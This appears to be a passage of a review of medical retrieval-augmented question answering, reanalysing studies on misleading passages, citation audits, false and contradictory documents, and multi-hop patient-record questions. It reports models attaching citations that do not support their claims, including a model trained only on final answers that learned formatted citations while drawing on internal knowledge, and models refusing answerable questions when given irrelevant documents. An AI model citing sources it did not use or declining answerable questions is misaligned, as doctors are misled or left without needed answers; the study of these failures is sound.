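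Kim and colleagues describe cases in which retrieved passages misled a model. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. With retrieval, it adopted an upper limit of 25 from a passage that did not fit the case and called the level abnormal. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved trials had used that dose. Both models understood "How long does this year's flu usually last?" as a question about a patient's symptoms until retrieved passages about flu seasons changed their interpretation. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

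The 6-point fall is one of the study's less certain results. It is a net change of 12 answers out of 200, which would not be statistically significant if, for example, 30 answers got worse and 18 got better. One false statement also makes an answer count as not factual, so the result is sensitive to expert disagreement about single statements.

There was a fair amount of such disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as

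$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the share of items on which two raters disagree and $D_e$ is the share on which they would disagree by chance. For factuality, alpha was 0.51. If about 6% of statements are false, chance disagreement is $2\times0.06\times0.94$, or 11.3%, and an alpha of 0.51 means that two experts disagreed on about 5.5% of statements. That is more than three times the 1.6-point effect that retrieval had on GPT-4o's statements. Kim and colleagues reply that the same expert judged all four answers to a question, so a strict expert would be equally strict with both versions. This removes a source of bias, but not the noise.

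The breakdown by question type doesn't resolve this either. In it, GPT-4o's factuality drops by about 2 points on patient questions and 1 point on exam questions, which fits the small drop in true statements but not the 6-point fall in fully factual answers.

Agreement was better on whether passages were relevant (0.76), whether answers were complete (0.74) and which passage a reference came from (0.93). The findings about retrieval and citation are therefore firmer than those about factuality. But they come from only two models from 2024 and one retriever, which was trained on keyword searches and poorly suited to long case descriptions. Kim and colleagues also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model on exam questions, and neither was consistently better, but they compared only answer accuracy, not passage relevance. A hospital that indexes only its own guidelines might get very different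 results.

The effect of retrieval on the answers is clearer in their completeness. The table gives the percentage of must-have statements that the answers included, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Where the must-have statement was | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| In a retrieved passage that the model cited | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
| In a retrieved passage that the model did not cite | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
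| In none of the retrieved passages | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

Retrieval helped when the model found and cited the right passage. But this happened for at most a third of the must-have statements, and both models' answers became less complete on the rest. Llama's completeness fell by 6.5 points on statements that no passage supported, some of which it had included without retrieval. Most likely, the models focus on the passages they are given and leave out information they would otherwise have included. Overall, completeness fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama.

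### Citations as proof

By linking each statement to the passage it cited, Kim and colleagues could also compare the factuality of statements with good and bad citations.

| What the statement cited | True statements, GPT-4o | True statements, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A reference the model supplied itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

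For GPT-4o, the quality of a citation made almost no difference to whether the statement was true. A doctor who finds that one of its citations is irrelevant should raise the estimated chance that the statement is false from about 3% to about 5%. A verification module that deleted every statement with an irrelevant citation would remove about 20 true statements for each false one. For Llama it would remove about 6, which might be acceptable in some settings. A citation check therefore becomes a weaker test of truth as the model gets better, because a better model is usually right for reasons unrelated to the passage.

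This comparison doesn't quite test faithfulness, though, because a passage counts as "relevant" if it supports any of the must-have statements for the question, even if it doesn't support the statement that cites it. Conversely, a passage on warfarin dosing might be irrelevant to the doctor's question and still support a sentence about dosing. Testing faithfulness requires checking each claim against its own source, as citation audits do.

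*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. Invented sources are still common when models write references themselves. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, an audit in neurocritical care, found that more than one in four references matched no real publication. Retrieval largely solves this problem. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that 99% of the links from GPT-4 worked with web search, compared with 69% without it.

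Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, an automated audit of whether the sources a model cites support its claims. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic's patient website, the physicians' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum AskDocs. Five models answered them with sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single statements and checked each statement against every source in that answer, counting it as supported if at least one source supported it. On 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time.

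With web search, GPT-4's sources supported 69% of its statements and fully supported 54% of its answers. Without search, the figures were 42% and 23%. Part of the shortfall with search arose because GPT-4 gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, despite explicit instructions to cite them. Excluding those answers would raise the share with full support from 54% to about 68%. Nearly 80% of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions had full support, compared with about 30% of answers to the Reddit questions, which are more open-ended and closer to what patients ask.

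These models date from January 2024. The best recent evidence is from a public search product. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote a grading rubric for each question. A classifier found that the cited pages supported 47% of the cited statements it could check. Because the classifier was stricter than human coders, Agnoli and colleagues corrected this figure to an estimated 57% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Counting uncited factual statements as unsupported would lower the estimate to about 40%.

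The two audits show that an answer with a list of real, working links often contains claims that the links don't support. They don't establish that citations got worse between 2024 and 2026, because they used different systems, questions and criteria for support. Wu and colleagues accepted support from any source in the answer, whereas Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page attached to the statement.

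Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against the physicians' rubrics, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. How well an overview's citations supported it had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.01). Overviews without citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40% and 39% of the available points). On shorter questions, the correlation between support and the combined score was only 0.06. These findings agree with Kim and colleagues' GPT-4o result, and they come from a newer model, many more questions and a more direct measure of support.

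One possible reason support and accuracy would be unrelated is that the system writes from internal knowledge and finds citations afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this, but Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a system that works this way in *MedCite*. GPT-4o answered biomedical questions without any documents, and a search then attached the three best-matching PubMed abstracts to each statement. Citation recall, the share of statements that the attached abstracts together fully support, was 80%, and citation precision, the share of abstracts that support their statement at least partly, was 81%. The abstracts could not have influenced the answers, so good citation scores are not evidence that a model used its sources.

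Training can make unsupported claims more common. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), 20.5% of claims from Llama-3.1-8B with standard RAG had no citation or were not supported by any cited source, compared with 31.8% for a model whose training rewarded only correct final answers. That model had learned to produce correctly formatted citations while filling in the claims from internal knowledge.

Doctors may trust citations more than they should. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians described checking the references to validate an answer, and the references gave them a sense of security. One physician described checking which sources the tool had used. That can catch an unreliable website, but it would miss a claim attributed to a good source that doesn't support it. A citation is still a useful place to start reading, if the doctor has time.

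### Where the main bottleneck lies

Nourbakhsh and colleagues say the main bottleneck is how models use evidence, but Kim and colleagues say there are two bottlenecks: retrieval finds too little, and models select badly from what it finds.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of successful retrieval. In Kim and colleagues' data, the search found at least one relevant passage for 69% of questions but covered only 33% of the must-have statements. If one relevant passage is enough, retrieval mostly worked and the remaining failures look like the model's fault, but judged by coverage of the must-have statements, it mostly failed. Requiring only one relevant passage is reasonable for PubMedQA questions, where one abstract contains the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used questions of this kind to test models with adequate passages. Coverage is a more appropriate measure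 when a patient needs a diagnosis, a warning and a plan.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes the same gap outside medicine, in tests of ten proprietary frontier models and three open ones. Similarity search was more reliable at finding at least one relevant passage than at finding every passage a multi-part question required. Since these models are much stronger than GPT-4o, the result suggests that better reading does not make up for missing evidence.

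Sivakumar and colleagues published RAG-X in March 2026 as an attempt to separate the two kinds of fault automatically. One test checks whether any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, based on matching words or similar meaning. The other uses a score from another model to check whether the model's answer adheres to the passages. Together, the tests sort each question into one of four groups. The table shows the results for the 59 questions about US preventive-care guidelines, with Llama-3.1-8B and the best retriever.

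| | Answer adheres to the passages | Answer does not adhere |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the reference answer | 49.2% ("effective use") | 8.5% ("information blindness") |
| Passages do not contain it | 33.9% ("lucky guess") | 8.5% ("correct rejection") |

By this count, retrieval failed on 25 of the 59 questions, while the model did not use a retrieved answer on only 5 of the other 34. This suggests that retrieval was the main source of error, as did the errors that Vach and colleagues sorted by hand in their study of German guidelines.

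Sivakumar and colleagues present the "lucky guess" figure as the share of answers that were right without support, but neither test checks whether an answer is right. The model answered 42 questions correctly, so if all 29 answers in the "effective use" group were correct, at most 13 of the 20 "lucky guesses" could have been. The only firm conclusion is that at least 8 correct answers had no retrieved passage containing the answer, because the search succeeded on only 34 questions. For some "lucky guesses", a passage may also have contained the answer in words that the matching rule missed. Even so, the adherence score averaged 0.84 out of 1, which alone would have suggested a well-grounded system.

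The evidence for the opposite view is strongest where the documents are good. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar whose document collection held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries. But adding passages lowered its HealthBench score, by 0.01 with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 with a 33-billion-parameter model. *MAM-AI* concludes that the bottleneck has moved from retrieval to grounding, but leaves open whether the models failed to use good passages or the passages added little for these questions. A relevant passage can still lack most of what a good answer needs, so the 96.5% figure may overstate how useful the collection was.

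The completeness results of Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much each repair would be worth. With retrieval, GPT-4o gained 3.5 points on must-have statements in passages it cited, lost 4.7 on those in passages it neglected, and lost 2.1 on those that no passage contained. Suppose that a better search had found the missing two thirds of the statements and GPT-4o had cited them all. Moving them from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 3.5 would add $0.67\times5.6$, or about 3.8 points of completeness. Perfect selection from the existing passages would add at most $0.33\times8.2$, or 2.7 points, and less in practice, because GPT-4o already cited some of that third. (This assumes that the newly found statements would behave like the ones already found, which is generous.)

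Retrieval was therefore probably the larger of GPT-4o's two bottlenecks, and the filtering and query rewriting that Kim and colleagues went on to test targeted the right stage. But neither would have made the answers complete. Even when GPT-4o had cited a passage that supported a must-have statement, it left that statement out 28% of the time. The passage was already in the prompt, so better retrieval cannot fix these omissions, but a module that compares the finished answer with the passages it cites might.

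## Controlled tests with irrelevant, insufficient and false documents

A real search returns good and bad passages together, so it is hard to tell how much harm the bad ones do. In a controlled test, researchers choose how many of the documents in the prompt are useful, irrelevant or false, then compare the answers to the same questions as they change the mixture.

The claim that medical question answering needs specialized modules comes from MedRGB, a controlled test that Ngo and colleagues published in November 2024. It showed real weaknesses in that year's models, but its numbers are harder to interpret than its conclusion suggests. Later tests give clearer evidence, especially about false documents.

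### How MedRGB worked

MedRGB uses 3,480 questions from MedQA, the MMLU medical subsets, PubMedQA and BioASQ. For each question, GPT-4o wrote several search topics, and MedCPT fetched three passages per topic from the MedRAG collection. Ngo and colleagues call the retrieved texts "signal" documents. A second version used Google, with GPT-4o summarizing the web pages, but the figures below are from the MedCPT version.

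"Signal" is too strong a name, because these are the documents that the search returned for each question, and nobody checked whether they were useful. One printed example is about an emaciated 17-year-old gymnast whose periods have stopped, but one of its signal documents describes how obesity affects the menstrual cycle.

Ngo and colleagues ran the standard test, in which every document in the prompt is a signal document, on all seven models. The other three tests vary the share $p$ of useful or correct documents. To save money, the team ran these only on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b. They conclude that "even the most advanced models" struggled with integration, noise and misinformation, but they did not run those three tests on GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven.

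In the standard test, GPT-4o's accuracy on MedQA fell from 89.5% without retrieval to 83.7% with five documents, so retrieval must have turned at least 6.5% of its correct answers into wrong ones. With 20 documents, its accuracy was 86.9%. Llama-3-70b lost 9.3 points with five documents. But on PubMedQA, GPT-4o gained 18.6 points with 20 documents, similar to the gains in other studies.

The MedQA loss conflicts with Li and Zhu's result, a gain of 2.8 points for the same model on the same exam. MedRGB drew five passages at random from everything the search had returned, whereas a normal system passes on the five highest-ranked, which may explain part of the difference. Random selection would also explain why 20 documents did better than five.

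### Irrelevant documents and the option to decline

The sufficiency test mixes signal documents with noise documents that belong to other questions, and adds "insufficient information" to the answer options. The model is prompted to pick out the relevant documents first. If there are none, it should answer from its own knowledge when certain and choose "insufficient information" when unsure.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on BioASQ with five documents. The last two columns follow from the other figures.

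| Signal documents ($p$) | Correct | "Insufficient information" | Wrong | Correct among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 94% |
| 20% | 60.8% | 25.9% | 13.3% | 82% |
| 40% | 70.9% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 83% |
| 60% | 76.5% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 84% |
| 80% | 80.6% | 6.8% | 12.6% | 86% |
| 100% | 81.6% | 6.2% | 12.2% | 87% |

When GPT-4o-mini was given only irrelevant documents, it answered far fewer questions correctly because it declined to answer. It gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, compared with 17.1% when it had no documents at all. Including a single signal document almost restored the share of correct answers.

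Declining to answer can be the right response. When all the documents were noise, GPT-4o-mini declined 97.2% of PubMedQA questions, each of which asks about the result of a single study that the model had not been shown. But it could answer 82.9% of BioASQ questions correctly from internal knowledge, so it could have correctly answered most of the questions it declined there. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a young woman with a first episode of hives. The model correctly chose to treat the symptoms when it had no documents, but declined to answer when it had five irrelevant ones.

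On MedQA, the refusals were also poorly targeted. With five noise documents, GPT-4o-mini refused to answer 32% of the questions and got 80% of the rest right. Without documents, its accuracy on all the questions was 79%. Unless the noise lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered, it was almost as likely to refuse questions it could answer correctly without documents as questions it couldn't.

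Refusals account for some of the lost accuracy even when every document is a signal document. On BioASQ, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.6% in this test, compared with 85.3% in the standard test. It got 87% of the questions it answered right, so refusals explain the whole gap. On MedQA, its score fell from 77.1% to 73.3%, but it declined only 1.1% of questions, so refusals explain little of the drop.

The models were also bad at labeling documents as relevant or irrelevant, but this did not hurt their answers much. Given 20 documents, 16 of them noise, GPT-4o-mini labeled only 22% of the documents correctly on MedQA. It still answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.8% when all 20 were signal documents. With five signal documents and no noise, it labeled only half of them relevant. Ngo and colleagues suspect that models judge relevance more strictly when there is no noise for comparison.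 A simpler explanation is that many of the signal documents were irrelevant.

### Sub-questions and false documents

In the integration test, the model must answer a sub-question about each signal document before it answers the main question. When four of the five documents were noise, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than in the sufficiency test, at 73.0% compared with 60.8% on BioASQ and 80.5% compared with 66.5% on MMLU. Ngo and colleagues conclude that sub-questions help a model find the relevant documents.

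Another possibility is that the sub-questions contributed nothing, and scores rose because the integration prompt, as they summarize it, does not offer "insufficient information" as an answer. In the sufficiency test, GPT-4o-mini had declined 25.9% of these BioASQ questions. If it had been forced to answer them and got 47% right, its score would have risen by $0.259\times0.47$, or 12.2 points, which is the entire gain. Random guessing would get about 50% right, since BioASQ questions are yes or no. On the other datasets, the accuracy needed to explain the entire gain is 38% for PubMedQA, 41% for MedQA and 68% for MMLU, all below the model's accuracy without documents.

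When all the documents were signal documents, the sub-questions lowered exam scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.6% on MedQA, compared with 77.1% in the standard test, although it answered about 82% of the sub-questions correctly. Ngo and colleagues call this a failure to integrate information, but GPT-4o wrote each sub-question from a single document, whether or not the main answer depended on it. In the gymnast example with two signal documents, the model answered one sub-question about obesity and one about thyroid failure, then wrongly attributed the patient's condition to the thyroid. Later benchmarks use questions that require several documents.

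In the robustness test, all the documents are on topic, but only a share $p$ of them are correct and the rest contain false statements. The prompt warns the model about possible errors, but GPT-4o-mini still accepted most of the false documents. On MedQA, it recognized 14% of the documents as false when all of them were false, and 95% as true when all of them were true. A model that called every document true would score 0% and 100%.

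The effect on the main answers varied by dataset. On BioASQ, GPT-4o-mini scored 70.6% with only false documents and 85.3% with only correct ones. On MedQA, it scored 71.4% with either. The false statements were about the sub-questions, which often had little bearing on the exam question.

Ngo and colleagues note that models scored higher with false documents than with irrelevant ones, and suggest that the models extract useful information even from false documents. This comparison again mixes a test that lets the model decline to answer with one that apparently doesn't. The models also gave more wrong answers with false documents than with irrelevant ones, as the table shows for GPT-4o-mini with five documents.

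| Dataset | Wrong without documents | Wrong with only irrelevant documents | Wrong with only false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 17.1% | 0.6% | 29.4% |
| PubMedQA | 53.0% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| MedQA | 20.8% | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| MMLU | 11.7% | 4.1% | 19.6% |

A wrong answer with a citation is more dangerous than no answer, because a doctor may act on it instead of looking elsewhere. By this measure, false documents were much more dangerous than irrelevant ones.

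MedRGB recommended building specialized modules because of these failures, but it did not test any. The closest it came was including two steps in the prompts, sorting the documents and answering sub-questions. When all the documents were signal documents, scores with each step were lower than in the standard test on both exams, though separate modules might still do better.

### Random noise and near misses

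MedRGB probably makes irrelevant documents look easier to handle than they are. If MedRGB included the question about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, its noise documents might be about childhood asthma. A real search is more likely to return a passage about warfarin and a different antibiotic, or outdated advice about the right one.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which related but unhelpful passages made answers worse, while random passages did not. Stronger retrievers also returned passages that were more distracting, so a better retriever may give the model fewer bad passages, but ones that are harder to dismiss. Medicine is particularly exposed to this problem because, as *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) notes, clinically distinct conditions share surface features.

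The cleanest measurement is from outside medicine. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as state minimum wages. Each question came with three passages: a correct one, a near miss that was true of another year, place or entity, and a false one. The near miss and the false passage pointed to the same wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions on which six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, chose that wrong answer after answering correctly without any passage.

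| Misleading passage | Alone | Together with the correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

Near misses were thus a serious problem only when the correct passage was absent. Kim and colleagues' expert review showed that it is often absent in medical retrieval. A retrieval module that finds the correct passage might therefore help more than one that removes near misses.

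The models recognized only 62.4% of near misses as inapplicable, although each stated its year or place outright. Even when they did, they chose the near miss's answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved the errors from near misses. But most of the improvement came from extra refusals, and accuracy fell even when the correct passage was present.

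*CLADE* (2026) found a related problem with pages that give the right category but not the specific answer. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained on 45% to 84% of questions when the page had no information on the point, but on only 18% to 55% when it named the category. Because the category questions were also harder, *CLADE* compared each result with the same model's abstentions without any page. Pages with no information on the point raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, while pages that named the category raised it by 14.7. Slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong.

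*MedFact* (2025) tested how well models find errors in Chinese medical texts, with and without retrieved references. Journals and clinical guidelines helped less than references closely matched to the task, and sometimes made the models miss more errors than they did without retrieval. A hospital that restricts its index to authoritative sources still has to make sure those sources cover what its doctors ask.

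### When the documents do not contain the answer

Models can abstain when evidence is missing, but small and large models get this wrong in different ways. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which small models often abstained or made errors even when the passages were sufficient, while large models tended to answer even when the passages were insufficient. In MedRGB, GPT-4o-mini refused unnecessarily many times, as the small models did, so its results there are a poor guide to how stronger models fail.

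*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with good, degraded, missing and misleading passages. Telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes this result as consistent with its own. A false passage looks like sufficient evidence, so it gives the model no reason to abstain.

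Patient records raise the same problem, because a doctor may ask about something that nobody wrote down. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions whose correct answer is always "insufficient information". With the full record in the prompt, four models abstained on 70% to 91% of these questions and invented answers to the rest. All four improved by 5 to 30 percentage points when they saw only the last visit.

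*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) reports far worse results from another set of questions about long patient histories. Four models averaged 14.8% on unanswerable questions when given the full history and 33.5% when semantic search selected parts of it. The gap between the two studies is probably due mostly to the second set's adversarial design. In both studies, models were worse at recognizing unanswerable questions when they had the whole record. Longer prompts alone are therefore unlikely to make retrieval unnecessary for this kind of question. Selection has a drawback, though, because semantic search scored 50.2% on answerable questions, below two other ways of selecting from the history.

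### Contradictory, outdated and retracted sources

Medical sources contradict each other even when nobody has altered them. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models six standard patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines, including how to take it and what its side effects are. The models answered from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and the reference answers came from official Australian medicine leaflets. Each model received the five abstracts that best matched the question, the five that most contradicted the other retrieved abstracts, or the five that least contradicted them.

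Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered ROUGE-1, the measure of shared words, by 18.2%, but their results show a drop of about 13%. Averaged over the five models, the score fell from 0.131 with the best-matching abstracts to 0.114 with the most contradictory. It also fell by 9%, to 0.118, with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss came from using abstracts that matched the question less well. Contradiction itself accounts for perhaps 4%, and ROUGE-1 doesn't measure whether the advice is good.

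The study also did not test the effect of outdated evidence. The abstracts span 50 years, but none of the three conditions compares old ones with new ones. Javadi and colleagues found that contradictions were more common among recent abstracts. However, they scored each pair of abstracts by the highest contradiction probability among all closely matching pairs of sentences. Longer abstracts have more such pairs, and so more chances of a high score, which may explain part of the trend if recent abstracts are longer.

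The best medical evidence on conflicting sources comes from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), which paired 920 real web pages that answer a health question correctly with 920 that answer it incorrectly. The questions are yes or no, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) repeated the test on six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, most of them newer than those in the original study. The table shows accuracy.

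| Pages in the prompt | GPT-4o | Average of the six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Correct page | 97.5% | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1% | 71.4% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose 20 points with a correct page and fell 13 with an incorrect one. With both pages, it was more accurate than with none, but its accuracy varied by 13 points depending on their order. Reversing the order changed between 11% and 25% of the open-weight models' answers. A retriever orders passages by how well they match the question, so whether the correct page comes first is largely down to chance.

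These results should be read with caution. The 920 pairs cover only 81 questions. Since 73.5% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answered "no" would score nearly as high as GPT-4o did without documents. The prompts also told the models to answer from the given pages and did not let them decline, so a model that repeated the incorrect page was following instructions.

Newer models were not clearly better at resisting incorrect pages. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six, scored 87.2% without documents, the highest of the group, but only 36.5% with the incorrect page. Medical training may help, but the evidence is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found that Meditron3-8B, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 23 points higher than Llama when both were given the incorrect page. When Han and colleagues repeated the test with a slightly different prompt format, the advantage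 was under 9 points.

The models' confidence did not help identify wrong answers either. With the correct page, confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 6 points on average. With the incorrect page, the gap was 46 points, and the models were no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Declining to answer the quarter of questions with the lowest confidence therefore made accuracy on the rest about 1 point worse. Han and colleagues did better with a separate detector of confident errors, but only when they trained it on the same condition they tested it on, such as incorrect pages alone, and in a working system that condition would be unknown.

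The text of a retracted paper often gives no sign that anything is wrong. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models misclassified the article as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. They had no internet access, and a human reader with only the abstract would presumably struggle too. Checking papers against a list of retractions would fix this more reliably than using a better language model.

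### Newer and stronger models

Strong recent models tolerate similar but wrong documents well, at least when the right document is among them. In the rare-case benchmark by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 77.0% with one case report from a keyword search, 81.2% with three and 80.1% with five. At least four of the five reports described patients other than the one in the question, yet the model did better than with a single report. It scored 89.8% when it received only the correct report, so a perfect search could add 8 to 10 points on these questions compared with three or five retrieved reports.

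False documents still mislead strong models, although less often than small ones. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*RAG-Stress*, 2026) tested 15 systems on questions that each had answered correctly without documents, this time adding a passage that supported a specific wrong answer. One prompt let the model overrule the documents from its own knowledge, while a strict prompt told it to give the documents priority even if they seemed wrong. The table shows how often each system switched to the wrong answer on general trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the passage.

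| System | Prompt allows own knowledge | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Average of seven commercial or large models | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Average of four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Average of four models trained to search | 37.6% | 48.0% |

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 date from 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. Even with the permissive prompt, GPT-5.6 abandoned a correct answer in about one in twelve cases. The four models trained to search were the most easily misled, perhaps because their training rewarded them for relying on what they found. If so, that would be a concern for agentic retrieval, in which the model decides what to search for. However, these models differ from the others in too many ways to attribute the result to training alone.

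The strict prompt roughly doubled the error rate of the strongest models. Developers of medical tools still have good reasons to use a prompt like it, because it makes answers easier to trace to a guideline and lets an updated guideline override what the model learned in training. But in a separate test of two 8-billion-parameter models, Zhou and colleagues found that strict instructions increased switches to the wrong answer by 10 to 14 points and did not clearly increase the number of errors that a correct document fixed.

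Always trusting the model over the documents is also unsafe. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which describes a system for settling conflicts between the two, cites an analysis in which the model's internal knowledge and the retrieved evidence disagreed in 19.2% of cases. The model was right in 47.4% of these disagreements and the evidence in 52.6%, so always favoring either one would have given the wrong answer in about half of them.

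Strong models can also fail by ignoring the documents while appearing to use them. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scientific questions with noisy passages. Both models wrote relevant answers, mostly from internal knowledge, but still attached citations. GPT-5.5 generally led the competition's official scores, but its citation faithfulness was only 0.417 out of 1. A more cautious pipeline abstained when the passages lacked the answer, and scored lower. If medical systems behave the same way, noise will seem harmless in accuracy tests, but doctors who open the citations will often find that they don't support the answer.

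## Tests that require combining evidence from several documents

MedRGB's integration test used sub-questions that often had little to do with the main answer, so its results are weak evidence about whether models can combine facts. Better tests use multi-hop questions, which no single document answers and which require a system to go from one document to the next.

### Why combining facts is harder than looking one up

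Suppose the doctor wants to know what happened the last time the warfarin patient took trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The answer is spread across five documents in the patient's record. A clinic note dates the prescription to March 2022. A laboratory report from a week later gives an INR of 6.1, far above her target. In a phone note, a nurse tells her to skip two doses of warfarin. An emergency department note mentions a long nosebleed, and another laboratory report shows the INR back at 2.4.

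One search is unlikely to find all of this. The laboratory reports don't include the antibiotic's name, and the record may contain a hundred INR results that match the query equally well. The system has to find the prescription first, because without its date it can't limit a second search to INR results from the following weeks.

The answer also has to include every important fact. If it leaves out the nosebleed, the doctor may underestimate the danger of prescribing the same antibiotic again.

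If a system finds each of the five facts with probability 0.9, and finding one has no effect on finding the others, the probability of finding all five is

$$0.9^5\approx0.59$$

A retriever would need to find each fact with probability 0.979 to find all five 90% of the time. If it finds each fact with probability 0.9, and the model includes each fact found in its answer with probability 0.9, the answer contains all five only $0.81^5$, or 35%, of the time.

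The 59% figure assumes that the system misses each fact independently, but the result depends heavily on which facts it misses together. If all five facts are in one discharge letter, the system finds either all of them or none, and the probability of finding all five is 0.9. If the system never misses two facts for the same question, the probability is only 0.5, so 59% is close to the worst case.

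The assumption also leaves out the order of the searches. Suppose each of the five facts can be found only after the one before it, with probability 0.9 at each step. The chance of finding all five is still 59%, but the average share of facts found drops from 90% to 74%, because missing one fact means missing all the later ones.

### Questions about real patient records

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested questions that require combining evidence from several documents, using the records of 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. Their benchmark, BRIE, covers what a doctor might want to know when admitting a patient to the hospital, and the answers must come from notes written before the admission.

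Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from the notes, then used them to write 675 questions with reference answers. Physicians reviewed each question, and 508 passed. Of these, 232 require facts from several hospital encounters, and the other 276 are single-hop. The median answer contains five facts, as in the warfarin example.

Nine models answered the questions, and each received the record in four ways: as many recent notes as fit in its prompt, the most recent 180,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 50 passages retrieved with BM25, and 50 passages retrieved with embeddings. Two Claude models also used agentic retrieval, in which they ran their own searches.

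The main score is fact recall, the share of the reference facts that an answer contains. An answer to the warfarin question that left out only the nosebleed would score 0.8.

When given as many recent notes as would fit, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best recall, 0.78. In the same setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.72. The open-weight Qwen 3.5 27B, which is small enough for a hospital to run itself, scored about 0.74, so using a stronger general model improved recall only a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the weakest, at 0.43.

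Average recall doesn't show how many answers were complete. If each fact had an independent 78% chance of appearing, an answer that needs five facts would be complete 29% of the time. The real share of complete answers is probably higher, because some questions need only one or two facts and the misses probably cluster in the hardest questions.

Short answers do not explain why the models missed facts, since 57% of the facts in Opus's answers with recent notes were not in the reference answers. Cahoon and colleagues checked such extra facts for a sample of 50 questions. They report that 99.2% of the facts in the sampled answers were faithful to the record, so the models' main failure was leaving facts out rather than inventing them.

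For example, when a patient came in with upper abdominal pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed earlier attacks of alcohol-related pancreatitis in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. The facts it gave were all true, but the answer made pancreatitis look more likely than the full record did. A doctor who doubts a statement can look it up, but would not easily notice an omission without reading the notes.

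The 99.2% may slightly overstate how faithful the models' answers were. The check counted a fact as faithful if some passage in the record supported it, so it may miss a true fact that the answer assigns to the wrong admission. When Opus worked from recent notes, it confused separate admissions for one patient's urinary infections and left out which bacterium had caused the latest infection and which antibiotics would work against it. With embedding retrieval, it found the culture report.

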